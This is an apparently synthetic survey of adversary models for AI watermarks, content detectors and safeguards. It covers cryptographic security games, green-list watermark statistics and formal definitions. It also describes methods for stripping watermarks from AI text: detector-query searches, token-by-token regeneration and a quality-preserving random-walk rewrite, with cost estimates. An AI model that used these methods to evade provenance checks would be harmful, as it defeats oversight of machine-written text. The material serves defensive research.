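# Adversary Models for AI Watermarks, Detectors and Safeguards

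## How cryptography states a security claim, and what AI watermarks, detectors and safeguards claim

An adversary model, or threat model, specifies what an attacker wants and knows, which services they can query, how much effort they can put in, and which changes they may make. Cryptographers attach one to every security claim because a system that holds against one attacker may fail against another. AI developers now make security claims too. Some put hidden marks in machine-written text and expect them to survive editing. Others sign files to record where they came from, sell tools for detecting whether a person or a chatbot wrote an essay, or train models to refuse dangerous requests. They publish many of these claims without an adversary model.

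Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), for example, explains the hidden mark that the company adds to text from its Claude models to comply with the EU AI Act. The company says that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", while a rewrite that replaces every word will. This is useful to an ordinary reader, but nearly everything an attacker would try lies between those two cases, and the attacker's chance of success depends a good deal on whether they can check each attempt against a detector.

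Cryptography once had the same problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes how early designers defended their algorithms with informal arguments, and people considered an algorithm secure until somebody broke it. Cryptographers fixed this by defining exactly what breaking a system would mean before arguing that it was secure.

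### The security game

That written-down contest is called a security game, and it has two players. The challenger runs the system honestly and holds its secrets. The attacker may be any efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time is at most polynomial in the key length. The game is hypothetical. *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a tutorial on electronic voting (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), describes it as a probability experiment that defines what security means.

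Public-key encryption gives the standard example. Anyone can use the public key to turn a message into a ciphertext, and only the holder of the private key can turn it back. The game runs as follows:

1. The challenger generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin, encrypts the first or the second message accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext.
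4. The attacker guesses which message is inside, and wins if the guess is right.

An attacker who ignores the ciphertext wins half the time. An attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus one half, and the scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible. An advantage is negligible if, as the key length k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², and one over every other power of k. The function 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, and at k = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The function 1/k³ is not negligible, because it never falls below 1/k⁴.

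Letting the attacker choose the messages is realistic, since eavesdroppers often know that a message is one of two things. It also makes some bad designs easy to spot. If a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both candidates with the public key, compare the results with the ciphertext, and win every time. Because the definition covers all efficient attackers, a proof of security applies even to efficient strategies that nobody has thought of yet.

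The baseline changes with the task. When the attacker must forge a signature, blind guessing almost never works, so the definition requires the whole probability of winning to be negligible, not just its excess over one half.

### Giving the attacker a decryption oracle

An oracle is a service that the attacker may query without seeing how it works. Giving the attacker an oracle changes the security claim, even when the encryption scheme stays the same. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) organised the field's definitions by pairing a goal with an attack model. The game above is called IND-CPA because its goal is indistinguishability (IND) and its attack model is the chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), in which the attacker can encrypt any message, as anyone with the public key can.

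Two stronger attack models also give the attacker a decryption oracle. In IND-CCA1 (CCA stands for chosen-ciphertext attack), the attacker may use the oracle only until the challenge ciphertext arrives. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses a computer while its owner is at lunch. In IND-CCA2, the attacker may keep using the oracle afterwards, on any ciphertext except the challenge.

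An example from Keeler and Smyth, small enough to check by hand, shows how much that last step matters. It uses a variant of ElGamal, a public-key encryption scheme. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The base is 5, the private key is 6, and the public key is 5⁶ = 8. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair (5ʳ, 5ᵐ × 8ʳ). With m = 2 and r = 3, the pair is (10, 12).

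Suppose the attacker offered the messages 1 and 2 and received the ciphertext (10, 12). The attacker multiplies the second number by 5 and gets (10, 14). This is a different ciphertext, so the IND-CCA2 rules allow the attacker to query the decryption oracle about it. The oracle returns 3. Multiplying by 5 added one to the hidden message, so the original was 2, and the attacker wins every time. A larger prime does not prevent this attack, because it uses the scheme's structure and does not require breaking the key. The attack is impossible under CCA1, because the attacker loses access to the oracle before receiving (10, 12).

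Bellare and colleagues proved that security under CCA1 does not imply security under CCA2, while IND-CCA2 implies all the other notions they compared. CCA2 lets an attacker use a decryption service on any ciphertext except the one under attack. The paper notes that this restriction, which can seem artificial, arises in protocols for agreeing on session keys. It also cites Daniel Bleichenbacher's result that a popular form of RSA encryption failed even IND-CCA1, which caused trouble in a popular protocol. A watermark detector that returns "marked" or "not marked" for any text is also an oracle, so a claim about the watermark needs to state who may query it.

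### What the attacker knows, and what a proof proves

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. The reason is that an operator can replace a leaked key in minutes but would have to replace every copy of the system if its design leaked.

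The principle matters for AI watermarks because providers often keep design details private. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to establish from outside, without the key, whether Claude's text carried the watermark that Anthropic said it did. The company had not disclosed settings such as how many preceding words the watermark depends on. A published test, run in ten configurations on a marked model, never found the watermark. Desyatirikov then showed on an open model that a one-line implementation choice can make that test miss an active watermark. A redesigned test did find a shift on the marked model that was absent from two sibling models, but the verdict under the pre-registered plan was inconclusive because the model refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions.

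With this kind of secrecy, an outsider's failure to find or remove a watermark is poor evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who has learned the design. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should plan for that attacker. The secrecy does not itself make the watermark weak.

Confidence in a public design comes from a reduction, a proof that anyone who wins the game could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. For ElGamal, the problem is to decide whether a value Z is gᵃᵇ or a random element, given a base g and the values gᵃ and gᵇ, where a and b are random secret exponents. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is that, in suitable number systems, no efficient algorithm does this noticeably better than guessing.

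Now suppose that some attacker wins the IND-CPA game against ElGamal with probability ½ + ε. A solver for the hard problem can put that attacker to work:

- The solver plays the challenger and hands over gᵃ as the public key.
- When the attacker names two messages, the solver tosses a coin, picks one, m, and returns the pair (gᵇ, gᵐ × Z).
- If Z is gᵃᵇ, this is a genuine ElGamal ciphertext, and the attacker guesses right with probability ½ + ε. If Z is random, it masks the message completely, and the attacker is right exactly half the time.
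- The solver answers "gᵃᵇ" whenever the attacker guesses right.

The solver therefore gives that answer more often in the genuine case, by a margin of ε. If ε were more than negligible, the assumption would be false.

A reduction's guarantee holds only while the hard problem stays hard, and a large quantum computer would solve this one. The guarantee also covers only the game in the theorem. The solver above never learns the private exponent a, so it could not answer decryption queries. No other proof could extend ElGamal's guarantee to IND-CCA2 either, because the (10, 14) trick breaks the scheme in that game.

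### Four kinds of AI measure

A watermark is a signal that a provider plants in content while the model is generating it, and that a detector with the right key can find later. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Providers want a watermark to preserve quality, survive changes to the content, resist forgery and be absent from content that the model did not produce. A keyed watermark can give an unusually strong guarantee on the last of these. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines the false-positive rate for any fixed piece of content, with the probability taken over the random choice of key, so a low rate protects every human author, however unusual their prose.

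Signed metadata is a digitally signed record attached to a file. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of a private signing key can make it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include software and news media companies. The signature protects the record against forgery but not removal. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page, lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its record. A missing signature is therefore not evidence that a person made the file.

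A post-hoc detector looks for accidental traces of machine authorship, such as phrases that language models often use, rather than a planted mark. Some detectors apply statistical measures, while others are classifiers trained on human and machine text. These detectors have no secret key, so their error rate cannot be defined over a random choice of key and depends instead on whose writing the developer tested. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that published error rates were typically above one in a thousand, and that such detectors could offer no theoretical guarantee on false positives. OpenAI withdrew its classifier because of low accuracy.

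A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a refusal trained into the model or a filter around it. Villa and colleagues apply the security game to safeguards. They ask separately whether the system behaves as specified when nobody attacks it and whether it still does so under attack, and they specify whether the attacker can see the model's internals, tamper with its training data or tamper with its input. Winning is harder to define than in encryption, where the attacker guesses a coin toss and anyone can check the guess. Here the attacker wins by obtaining an unhelpful or harmful answer, and Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for general-purpose systems. Their game assumes a yes-or-no test of each answer, so a theorem about a safeguard is only as meaningful as that test.

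### A green-list watermark in numbers

The best-known text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one from a list of weighted candidates. The watermark uses the preceding token to seed a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then slightly raises the weight of every green token before choosing. This makes green tokens appear more often than chance where several words would fit, but changes almost nothing where only one does, as with "Obama" after "Barack". In the version with a secret key, only someone who holds the key can rebuild the lists.

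The detector counts green tokens. If a text has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In a 200-token text with lists of equal size, someone who writes without knowledge of the lists will use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A marked text with 140 green tokens scores (140 − 100)/7.07, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which takes about 128 green tokens to reach and corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In their trial, marked texts of 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

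Suppose an attacker who lacks the key replaces half of the tokens at random. The 100 surviving tokens contribute about 70 green ones and the 100 new tokens about 50. The total of 120 gives a z of about 2.8, which is below the detector's threshold. By chance, roughly 8 in 100 such edited texts would still score above it. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 would catch about half of the edited texts, but it would also flag roughly one unwatermarked text in 400.

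This calculation treats the green list as fixed. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a variant that does fix it, using a single green list as the secret key. In the original scheme, each token's colour depends on its predecessor, so replacing one token also re-randomises the colour of the next. If the attacker replaces half the tokens at scattered positions, only about 50 tokens remain unchanged and still follow their original predecessor. The expected green count drops to 110 and z to 1.4. If the attacker instead replaces one block of 100 tokens, the count stays near 120.

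A longer text offsets the effect of replacement. If half the tokens are again replaced in an 800-token text with the same initial 70% green share and a fixed list, about 480 are green, compared with 400 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 14.1, so z is back at 5.7. Whether this watermark "survives the replacement of half the words" therefore depends on the length of the text, the version of the scheme and where the replacements fall.

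### The six fields of a complete claim

A security game specifies all these details in advance. AI watermarks, detectors and safeguards often lack a full game, but the same details can be stated in six fields.

- Goal. The attacker may want to remove a mark, forge one, extract the key or obtain a forbidden answer. Success at one need not bring success at another.
- Knowledge. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text made entirely of green tokens, with 200 tokens altered. An attacker who knows the lists can turn 400 tokens red and bring z down to 6.3. One who does not know them spoils about 200, which leaves z near 19.
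- Access. Zhao and colleagues list the possibilities, among them samples of marked text, free use of the marking model, a second model without a mark, and a detector that returns either a bare yes or no or a detailed score.
- Resources. This field covers money, computing time and numbers of queries. By the reckoning of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, recovering every list of a one-token-context watermark by brute force means submitting as many tokens to the detector as the square of the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens that is 2.5 billion, though an attacker can do damage with a partial set.
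- Permitted changes. Without a limit here, robustness is impossible. An attacker could throw the marked text away and hand in an unrelated page, and a detector with a low false-positive rate must pass it.
- Error rate or baseline. A claim needs the rate of false alarms, the rate of misses, and the kind and length of text to which both apply.

The last field is easy to get wrong for technical reasons. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score is only an approximation for green lists and produces more false positives than the formula predicts. Repetition can also inflate the count of green tokens. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name fifty times collects fifty green tokens from one chance pairing, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once. Misses are also concentrated in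 certain kinds of text, such as memorised passages, where the model has almost no choice of words. One such watermarked output scored −1.13, below the average for human text.

Consider the claim that a watermark "survives paraphrasing". The table fills in the fields for three attackers who all paraphrase, with illustrative numbers.

| Field | Student with a thesaurus | Rewriting program | Rewriting program with a detector |
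|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Remove the mark | Remove the mark | Remove the mark |
| Knowledge | That a mark exists | The full design, without the key | The full design, without the key |
| Access | One marked text | Many marked texts and a weaker, unmarked model | The same, plus yes-or-no answers from the detector |
| Resources | Ten minutes | One automatic rewrite | 1,000 rewrites and 1,000 queries |
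| Permitted changes | Synonyms for at most 10% of tokens | Any rewording that keeps the meaning | Any rewording that keeps the meaning |
| Error rate or baseline | 95% of edited 200-token texts still detected; 3 false alarms in 100,000 | 95% of rewritten 800-token texts still detected; same false-alarm rate | At most 5% of attackers end with an undetected text; same false-alarm rate |

The green-list watermark above should withstand the student, because with a tenth of the 200 tokens replaced, z is still about 5 with a fixed list and 4.6 with the original scheme. The second column is close to the threat model that Kirchenbauer and colleagues adopted. They assumed that the attacker's unmarked models are much weaker than the marked one, because anyone with an equally strong model wouldn't need the marked one. This assumption holds only while freely available models lag well behind. They also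 excluded paraphrasing by hand because it takes so much human work.

The third attacker keeps rewriting the text until the detector no longer flags it. A watermark that survives 95% of single rewrites offers little protection against this attacker. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of evading detection, an attacker with 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

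## Formal definitions of watermark security

A definition of watermark security must specify, among other things, whether an attacker can query the detector repeatedly. Researchers working on image and film watermarks wrote such definitions years before ChatGPT appeared, and it turned out that no useful scheme can satisfy one natural-looking version.

### Comparing a watermark with an ideal one

Attackers often broke early watermarks for pictures, sound and video almost as soon as they appeared. Theorists began by defining security against particular attacks. In a copy attack, an attacker transfers the mark from one picture to another that the owner never marked. In an ambiguity attack, an attacker turns an unmarked picture into a similar one that passes as marked, which confuses disputes about ownership. Hopper, Molnar and Wagner (2007), in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, objected that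 each new attack would then require another definition and new schemes. They wanted one definition that would also cover attacks nobody had found yet.

One definition of security compares a real scheme with an ideal one. Given some measure of the distance between two pictures, call them similar if that distance is at most δ. The ideal scheme keeps a list of every marked picture, and its detector answers "marked" exactly when the picture it is given is similar to one on the list. An attacker could escape detection only by damaging the picture, and could never pass off an unrelated picture as marked. The ideal scheme is impractical because every DVD player would need a live connection to the list, but it can still serve as a standard. A real scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can find a picture on which the real and ideal detectors give different answers.

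This version of the definition fails. The attacker asks the owner to mark a picture, receives a similar marked copy, and submits the original to the detector. The ideal detector returns "marked" because the original is similar to the copy on its list. A real detector has no list and should return "unmarked" because nobody has altered the original. The attacker therefore wins against every scheme that changes pictures only slightly, however good the scheme is.

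Hopper and colleagues repaired the game by adding pictures that the challenger draws at random from a stated distribution and marks, giving the attacker only the marked copies. The detector must output "marked" on anything similar to one of these copies, and "unmarked" on anything that is not similar to any marked picture. If a picture is similar only to one the attacker submitted for marking, either output is allowed. They compare this to a contest between a film studio and a hacker. The hacker can have films marked and test any film on a home DVD player, and wins by removing the mark from a studio film or by making a film that passes as marked without resembling anything the studio marked. A successful copy or ambiguity attack would win this game, so a scheme that meets the definition resists both.

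Whether any scheme can meet the definition depends on the distribution and the measure of distance. For random bit strings, with distance measured by the number of differing bits, Hopper and colleagues proved that if marking changes at most δ bits, some attacker wins with probability at least 1/2^(δ+1), which is one in 16 when δ is 3. They did not build a scheme from scratch that meets the definition, and they left finding even an artificial example as an open problem.

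They also defined two weaker conditions, closer to what engineers were building. A non-removable embedding hides a short message that an attacker cannot remove without distorting the picture by more than δ, though the attacker may be able to copy the message into another picture. A trusted registry can make up for this weakness. The owner registers each picture and embeds the registry's signed identifier in it. The detector uses the identifier to find the registered picture and checks that it resembles the one being tested, so it can reject a mark copied into a picture that looks different.

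The other condition requires only that attackers fail some fixed share of the time. Suppose attackers can remove a mark with probability 90% and forge one with probability 1%. The owner can mark the picture 20 times with independent keys and accept it if any mark remains. Removal then succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), but the chance of forgery may rise to 20%. Requiring several marks at once makes forgery harder and removal easier, and alternating the two rules eventually lowers both probabilities. After two rounds, the bounds are roughly 0.2% for removal and 10% for forgery, but the picture carries 320 marks, so the method works only if each mark distorts it very little.

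The paper's results also hold for attackers who can apply only transformations from a given list, such as the resizing and resampling in StirMark, a widely used test for image watermarks.

### Four games for generative models

Unlike a film studio marking a finished film, a company that marks AI text can plant the mark while the model is generating, so an unmarked original need not exist for an attacker to obtain. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes such a scheme as three algorithms. The first generates a secret key, the second answers prompts with marked text, and the third checks whether a text carries the mark.

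The table sets out the games for the four main properties. The entries for robustness and unforgeability follow *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026). In these two games, the designer chooses the test of closeness, such as "differs in at most 10% of positions".

| Property | Order of moves | What the attacker sees | The attacker wins if |
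|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-positive rate | The attacker fixes a text, then the challenger draws the key | Nothing that depends on the key | The detector flags the text |
| Undetectability | The challenger draws the key and tosses a coin, then the attacker sends prompts and guesses | The original model, plus a second model that is either the original again or the marked version | The guess is right noticeably more than half the time |
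| Robustness | The challenger draws the key, then the attacker sends queries and submits a text | Marked responses to any prompts, and the detector's verdict on any texts | The detector passes the text as unmarked, although a long enough passage is close to a response the attacker received |
| Unforgeability | As for robustness | As for robustness | The detector flags the text, although no long enough passage is close to any response the attacker received |

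If the provider publishes the detection key, the attacker in the last two games also receives it. Together, these two games describe the perfect scheme of 2007, in which the detector flags every text close to something the provider marked (robustness) and no other text (unforgeability).

### Which comes first, the text or the key

Written as a formula, a low false-positive rate means that, for every text x,

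Pr[the detector flags x] ≤ ε,

with the probability taken over the key, as before. Many papers call this property soundness when ε is negligible. The words "for every text" come before the key, and the order matters. If the key came first, the claim would be that a typical key flags no text at all, and a watermark like that would be useless because its detector must flag the model's own output.

For example, a toy detector might apply a secret function to the text, get ten bits that look random, and flag the text if all ten are zero. An essay written before the provider generated the key has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being falsely flagged. That guarantee holds, but it doesn't stop someone who can query the detector from finding a flagged text after about 1,024 attempts.

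The provider draws the key once, so if this detector flags an innocent paragraph, rerunning the test will give the same result until the key changes. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) points out that professors who check thousands of assignments need a very small ε. If ε is 1 in 1,024, a batch of 5,000 honest essays would produce about five false accusations on average.

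The guarantee also assumes that the author's text is independent of the key. Lin and colleagues describe an honest user who reads a model's answers and then rewrites them substantially. The result may still depend on the key, so the false-positive bound does not apply. They suggest that even text written entirely by people could come to depend on watermarking keys as marked text spreads. Unforgeability covers the honest rewriter, because the attacker in its security game can see marked text before producing new text.

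### Undetectability as a promise about quality

Write M for the original model and Wₖ for the version marked with key k. Christ and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if, for every efficient attacker A,

|Pr[A(M, M) = 1] − Pr[A(M, Wₖ) = 1]|

is negligible, where an output of 1 means "the second model is marked". A may send any prompts it likes and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) states the condition as an IND-CPA advantage, borrowing the name from encryption, and concludes that the green-list watermark and three other well-known schemes are detectable.

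The main benefit of undetectability is output quality rather than secrecy, despite the name. If an efficient test gave watermarked text lower scores on average, an attacker could use it to distinguish the watermarked model from the original. An undetectable watermark therefore causes no loss of quality that any efficient test could measure, including tests not yet invented. Christ and Gunn (2024) make this argument in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, though they accept that a provider might tolerate noticeable changes as long as the output stays good.

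The guarantee is much stronger if it must hold across many queries. A provider could use the same secret random seed for every response. Averaged over the choice of seed, any single response would then have exactly the same distribution as unwatermarked output, but the first word of every response would be biased in the same way. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a watermarked image model that produces excellent pictures, all of them of dogs, a flaw that checking one picture at a time would not reveal.

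Undetectability can hold only against attackers with limited computing power. An attacker with unlimited computing power could collect a moderate number of responses, try every possible key, and look for one with which the detector flags suspiciously many of them. Publishing the key also ends undetectability, since anyone can then run the detector, but it does not make the text any worse for uses unrelated to the key.

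### Why predictable text cannot carry a mark

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France in one word, and the model always answers "Paris". Under the false-positive rule, hardly any key may flag "Paris", so a marked model would have to give a different answer to be detected, and anyone would notice. A watermark is a choice among acceptable answers, so it cannot be added when only one answer is acceptable.

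Christ and colleagues measure how much choice the model had by the empirical entropy of its response, which is −log₂ p if the model gives that response with probability p. A response with probability 1/1,024 therefore has 10 bits. At most 2ᵗ different responses can have t bits or fewer, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. An attacker can therefore sample the marked and unmarked models a number of times that grows with 2ᵗ, and compare how often each of these responses appears. If the marked model favours responses that the detector flags using the key, the attacker will see a difference in the frequencies. This attack is easy at 10 bits but infeasible at 128 because it needs too many samples.

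Definitions require detection only when the particular response has enough entropy, because a model's average entropy can be high even when most of its responses have almost none. For example, a model that returns an empty answer 99% of the time and a random 10,000-bit string otherwise has an average entropy above 100 bits, yet 99% of its answers cannot carry an undetectable mark. The detector usually cannot check whether a response had enough entropy, since it does not have the prompt. A result of "unmarked" may mean that a person wrote the text, that somebody edited it, or that the model had little choice of words.

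A watermark needs more entropy to be robust. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) considers a model that writes a long sequence of "Zero" and "One", each with probability one half, so every token has one bit of entropy. An attacker who changes up to half of the tokens can reach at least half of all possible sequences. If the mark survived every such change, the detector would flag at least half of all random sequences, which breaks the false-positive rule.

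Newer robust schemes need less entropy. Earlier schemes that tolerate scattered edits, built from pseudorandom codes, generally needed many tokens with entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is roughly 17 bits for GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Mazor and colleagues reduced the requirement to one bit in a constant fraction of the tokens, for attackers who substitute tokens at random.

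### An undetectable mark that one comma removes

The ten-bit toy detector comes from a warm-up construction by Christ and colleagues, and it shows that undetectability implies little about removal. To mark a response, the provider generates candidates until the secret function returns ten zeros, which takes 1,024 attempts on average. The provider leaves responses with too little entropy unmarked. For the rest, the same response almost never comes up twice, and the function's values look random without the key. Picking the first candidate that passes is therefore like picking one at random, so users see the same variety of text as they would without the watermark.

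Changing one comma makes the function return a new value, unrelated to the old one. The edited text then passes as marked with probability 1/1,024, so this edit removes the undetectable mark 99.9% of the time.

A better construction can survive an edit as small as a comma, but Christ and colleagues also found an attack that works on every undetectable watermark if users can specify how a response begins. The attacker requests a response and keeps only its first token. In each later request, the attacker supplies the tokens kept so far as the opening and keeps only the next token, until the text is complete. Undetectability guarantees that each new token has almost exactly the distribution it would have in the unmarked model. The finished text is therefore practically indistinguishable from unmarked output, and the detector will not flag it.

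The attacker takes one token from each of thousands of responses and pays to resubmit the growing text at every step. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, 8,000 tokens would have cost about $960, compared with $0.48 for an ordinary response. This attack would not normally win the robustness game in the table, because the final text need not be close to any of the responses.

### Close copies, edited or forged

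A watermark can easily achieve low error rates if it doesn't have to survive editing. Zhang and colleagues imagine a provider that ends every response with the sentence "This text was generated by an AI model", which anyone can delete. Robustness definitions exclude such schemes by specifying which changes the watermark must survive, but they differ in how much freedom they give the attacker.

Christ and Gunn define robustness against a fixed process, such as one that deletes or replaces a given share of tokens at random. The process does not adapt to earlier marked responses or to the detector's results. The attacker in Lin and colleagues' game can use both to decide which words to change, so a proof of robustness to random edits does not carry over to that attacker. Lin and colleagues' definition is stronger, but it requires only that no efficient attacker can find an unflagged text close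 to a marked response, and such texts may still exist.

Unforgeability conflicts with robustness if it is defined as it is for digital signatures, where any change to a signed message invalidates the signature. Under that definition, every lightly edited text that still passed as marked would count as a forgery. Zhao and colleagues propose a robust check for detecting AI text and a separate, strict check for attributing exact wording to a provider. Lin and colleagues instead count a text as a forgery only if it is far from everything the attacker received.

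Their solution leaves a practical gap. Suppose a model writes that a minister did not take a bribe, and somebody deletes the word "not". The edited text is close to a genuine response, so the detector should flag it, and the definition does not count the edit as forgery. Lin and colleagues recognise that no single test of closeness will settle every question of blame, so they add a property called recoverability, which lets the verifier reconstruct the relevant passage of the original and see what changed.

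### Strong and weak watermarks

The robustness game depends on a chosen definition of closeness. Zhang and colleagues replace closeness with quality. They assume a function Q(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x between 0 and 1. The attacker receives the prompt and a marked response, and wins by producing a new response that the detector does not flag and that scores at least as high as the marked one. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes.

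Hopper and colleagues used "strong" differently. Their attacker must stay within distance δ of a marked picture, so a scheme that met their definition could still be weak in the newer sense.

The newer definition also has an unusual order of quantifiers. An attacker breaks a scheme at level ε only if it succeeds with probability at least ε for every model and every prompt. This suits Zhang and colleagues' paper, which aims to show that such an attacker exists and does so, under two assumptions, using a random walk through good responses. The definition would be a poor choice for a designer, because a scheme could count as unbroken if the attack fails on one prompt, even if it succeeds on all the others.

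The attacker in this game is quality-preserving, which means it must keep the text's quality but not its meaning, so it has much more freedom than a paraphraser. Suppose a student has a watermarked essay arguing that rival alliances caused the First World War. A semantics-preserving attacker has to make the same argument in other words, while a quality-preserving attacker may submit an essay that blames naval rivalry instead, as long as it would earn the same grade. The quality-preserving attacker is more realistic for homework because the student only wants the grade. But someone passing off a particular translation or contract as human work has to keep the meaning.

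A watermark that withstood every quality-preserving attacker would also withstand any paraphrase as good as the original. The converse is false, because a watermark might survive every faithful paraphrase and still disappear when the attacker substitutes a different, equally good text.

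## Impossibility proofs for attackers who may rewrite freely

A quality-preserving attacker may replace a marked answer with any other answer that is at least as good. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if two assumptions hold, such an attacker can efficiently remove any watermark that has a low false-positive rate. The attacker needs one marked response and its prompt, but doesn't need the key, access to the detector or knowledge of which scheme the provider uses. The theorem therefore covers both public watermarks and secret-key watermarks, which are the hardest kind to attack.

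The definitions in the proof favour the provider, who may change the model's internals to embed the watermark and whose detector may use the prompt as well as the response. An attack that succeeds against this provider also succeeds against one with fewer advantages.

### Two oracles and a random walk

The theorem assumes that the attacker has a quality oracle and a perturbation oracle. The quality oracle computes the quality score Q(x, y) for any response the attacker submits. An attacker could approximate this oracle by asking a chatbot to grade answers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the watermarked model itself could do the grading.

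The perturbation oracle takes a response and returns a randomly altered version. For example, it might blank out six words of an essay and have a small language model fill the gap. Many of the altered versions can be bad, because the theorem requires only that, for any response, the altered version is at least as good with some minimum probability ε_pert greater than zero.

The attacker can be much weaker than the watermarked model, because a small model that could never write the whole essay may still be able to rephrase six words of it.

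The attack runs as follows:

1. Score the marked response and record the result as q₀.
2. Ask the perturbation oracle for an altered version of the current text.
3. Score the altered version. If it reaches q₀, make it the current text. Otherwise throw it away.
4. Repeat until enough alterations have passed, then hand in the current text.

The attacker compares every candidate's score with that of the marked text, so the final text never scores worse. Its meaning may still change a lot; for example, an essay about rival alliances may become one about naval rivalry.

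This procedure is a random walk on a graph. Each point is a response that scores at least q₀, and an arrow runs from one response to another if the perturbation oracle can turn the first into the second. The theorem's second assumption is that every response in the graph can be reached from every other and that the walk is not periodic, as it would be if it visited one half of the graph on even steps and the other half on odd steps. As the walk gets longer, the probability of being at any particular response then approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on where the walk started. These values together form the stationary distribution.

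### Why the end point is unmarked

Neither oracle depends on the key, so the stationary distribution is the same whichever key the provider drew. A response drawn from that distribution is therefore independent of the key, like a human essay written before the key existed, and the detector flags it with probability at most ε_pos, the false-positive rate. After a long walk, the attacker's text comes from a distribution very close to the stationary one. If ε_dist is the remaining distance between the two distributions, the text is unmarked with probability at least (1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist), which is about 98.9% when ε_pos = 0.001 and ε_dist = 0.01.

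The provider's promise to rarely flag human writing also lets the attacker escape. The provider could make escape harder by flagging more texts, but a detector that flagged half of all good essays would still miss the attacker about half the time.

The attacker's threshold q₀ is the score of the marked response, which could vary with the key. Even then, if quality comes in L grades, the chance that the detector flags the output of a fully mixed walk is at most L × ε_pos. With ten grades and an ε_pos of one in a million, that chance is at most one in 100,000.

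In its simplest form, the theorem gives the attacker a success probability of only about (1 − ε_pos)/2, or 9/20 when the false-positive rate ε_pos is 1/10. The half arises because Zhang and colleagues assume good mixing only for marked responses of at least median quality, and count all other cases as failures. A fuller version replaces the median with any percentile. As that percentile falls, the success probability approaches 1 − ε_pos, the most any attacker without the key can achieve.

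### How long the walk takes

Up to a constant factor, the number of accepted steps needed is at most

(1/(1 − g)) × log(1/(π_min × ε)).

Here ε is the distance from the stationary distribution that the attacker will tolerate, and π_min is the stationary probability of the least likely good response. The number g is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the walk's transition matrix, excluding the leading eigenvalue of 1. It measures how slowly the effect of the starting point fades. If g is 0.99, the slowest-fading part of that effect shrinks by 1% at each step.

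If g = 0.99, π_min = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.01, the natural logarithm in the bound is about 74, so the bound is about 7,400 steps. If g is 0.9999 instead, the bound is about 740,000 steps. At one accepted step per second, the shorter walk takes about two hours and the longer one about eight and a half days. If only half of the suggestions pass, the attacker needs about twice as many queries.

The number of good responses affects the step count much less than g does. Lowering π_min to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ allows for a far larger set of responses but raises the number of steps only from 7,400 to about 70,000.

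Bottlenecks push g towards 1. If the good essays fall into two equally large groups, one for each thesis, and the walk mixes quickly within a group but crosses to the other with probability p at each step, then g is about 1 − 2p. A g of 0.99 corresponds to one crossing in 200 steps, and a g of 0.9999 to one in 20,000. Crossings may be rare because an essay halfway between two theses contradicts itself, and the quality oracle rejects it.

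The graph of good essays is far too large to compute g directly. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a convergence rate for an idealised text with n sentences, each with its own list of acceptable phrasings. At each attempt the attacker picks a sentence and draws a new phrasing, which passes with probability τ. If the phrasing of one sentence does not affect the others, the distance from the stationary distribution after k attempts is at most n × e^(−τk/n). For 20 sentences and τ = ½, about 300 attempts bring this bound down to 0.01. If only 1% of rewrites pass, it takes about 15,000. Sentences in a real essay depend on each other, so these numbers are optimistic for the attacker.

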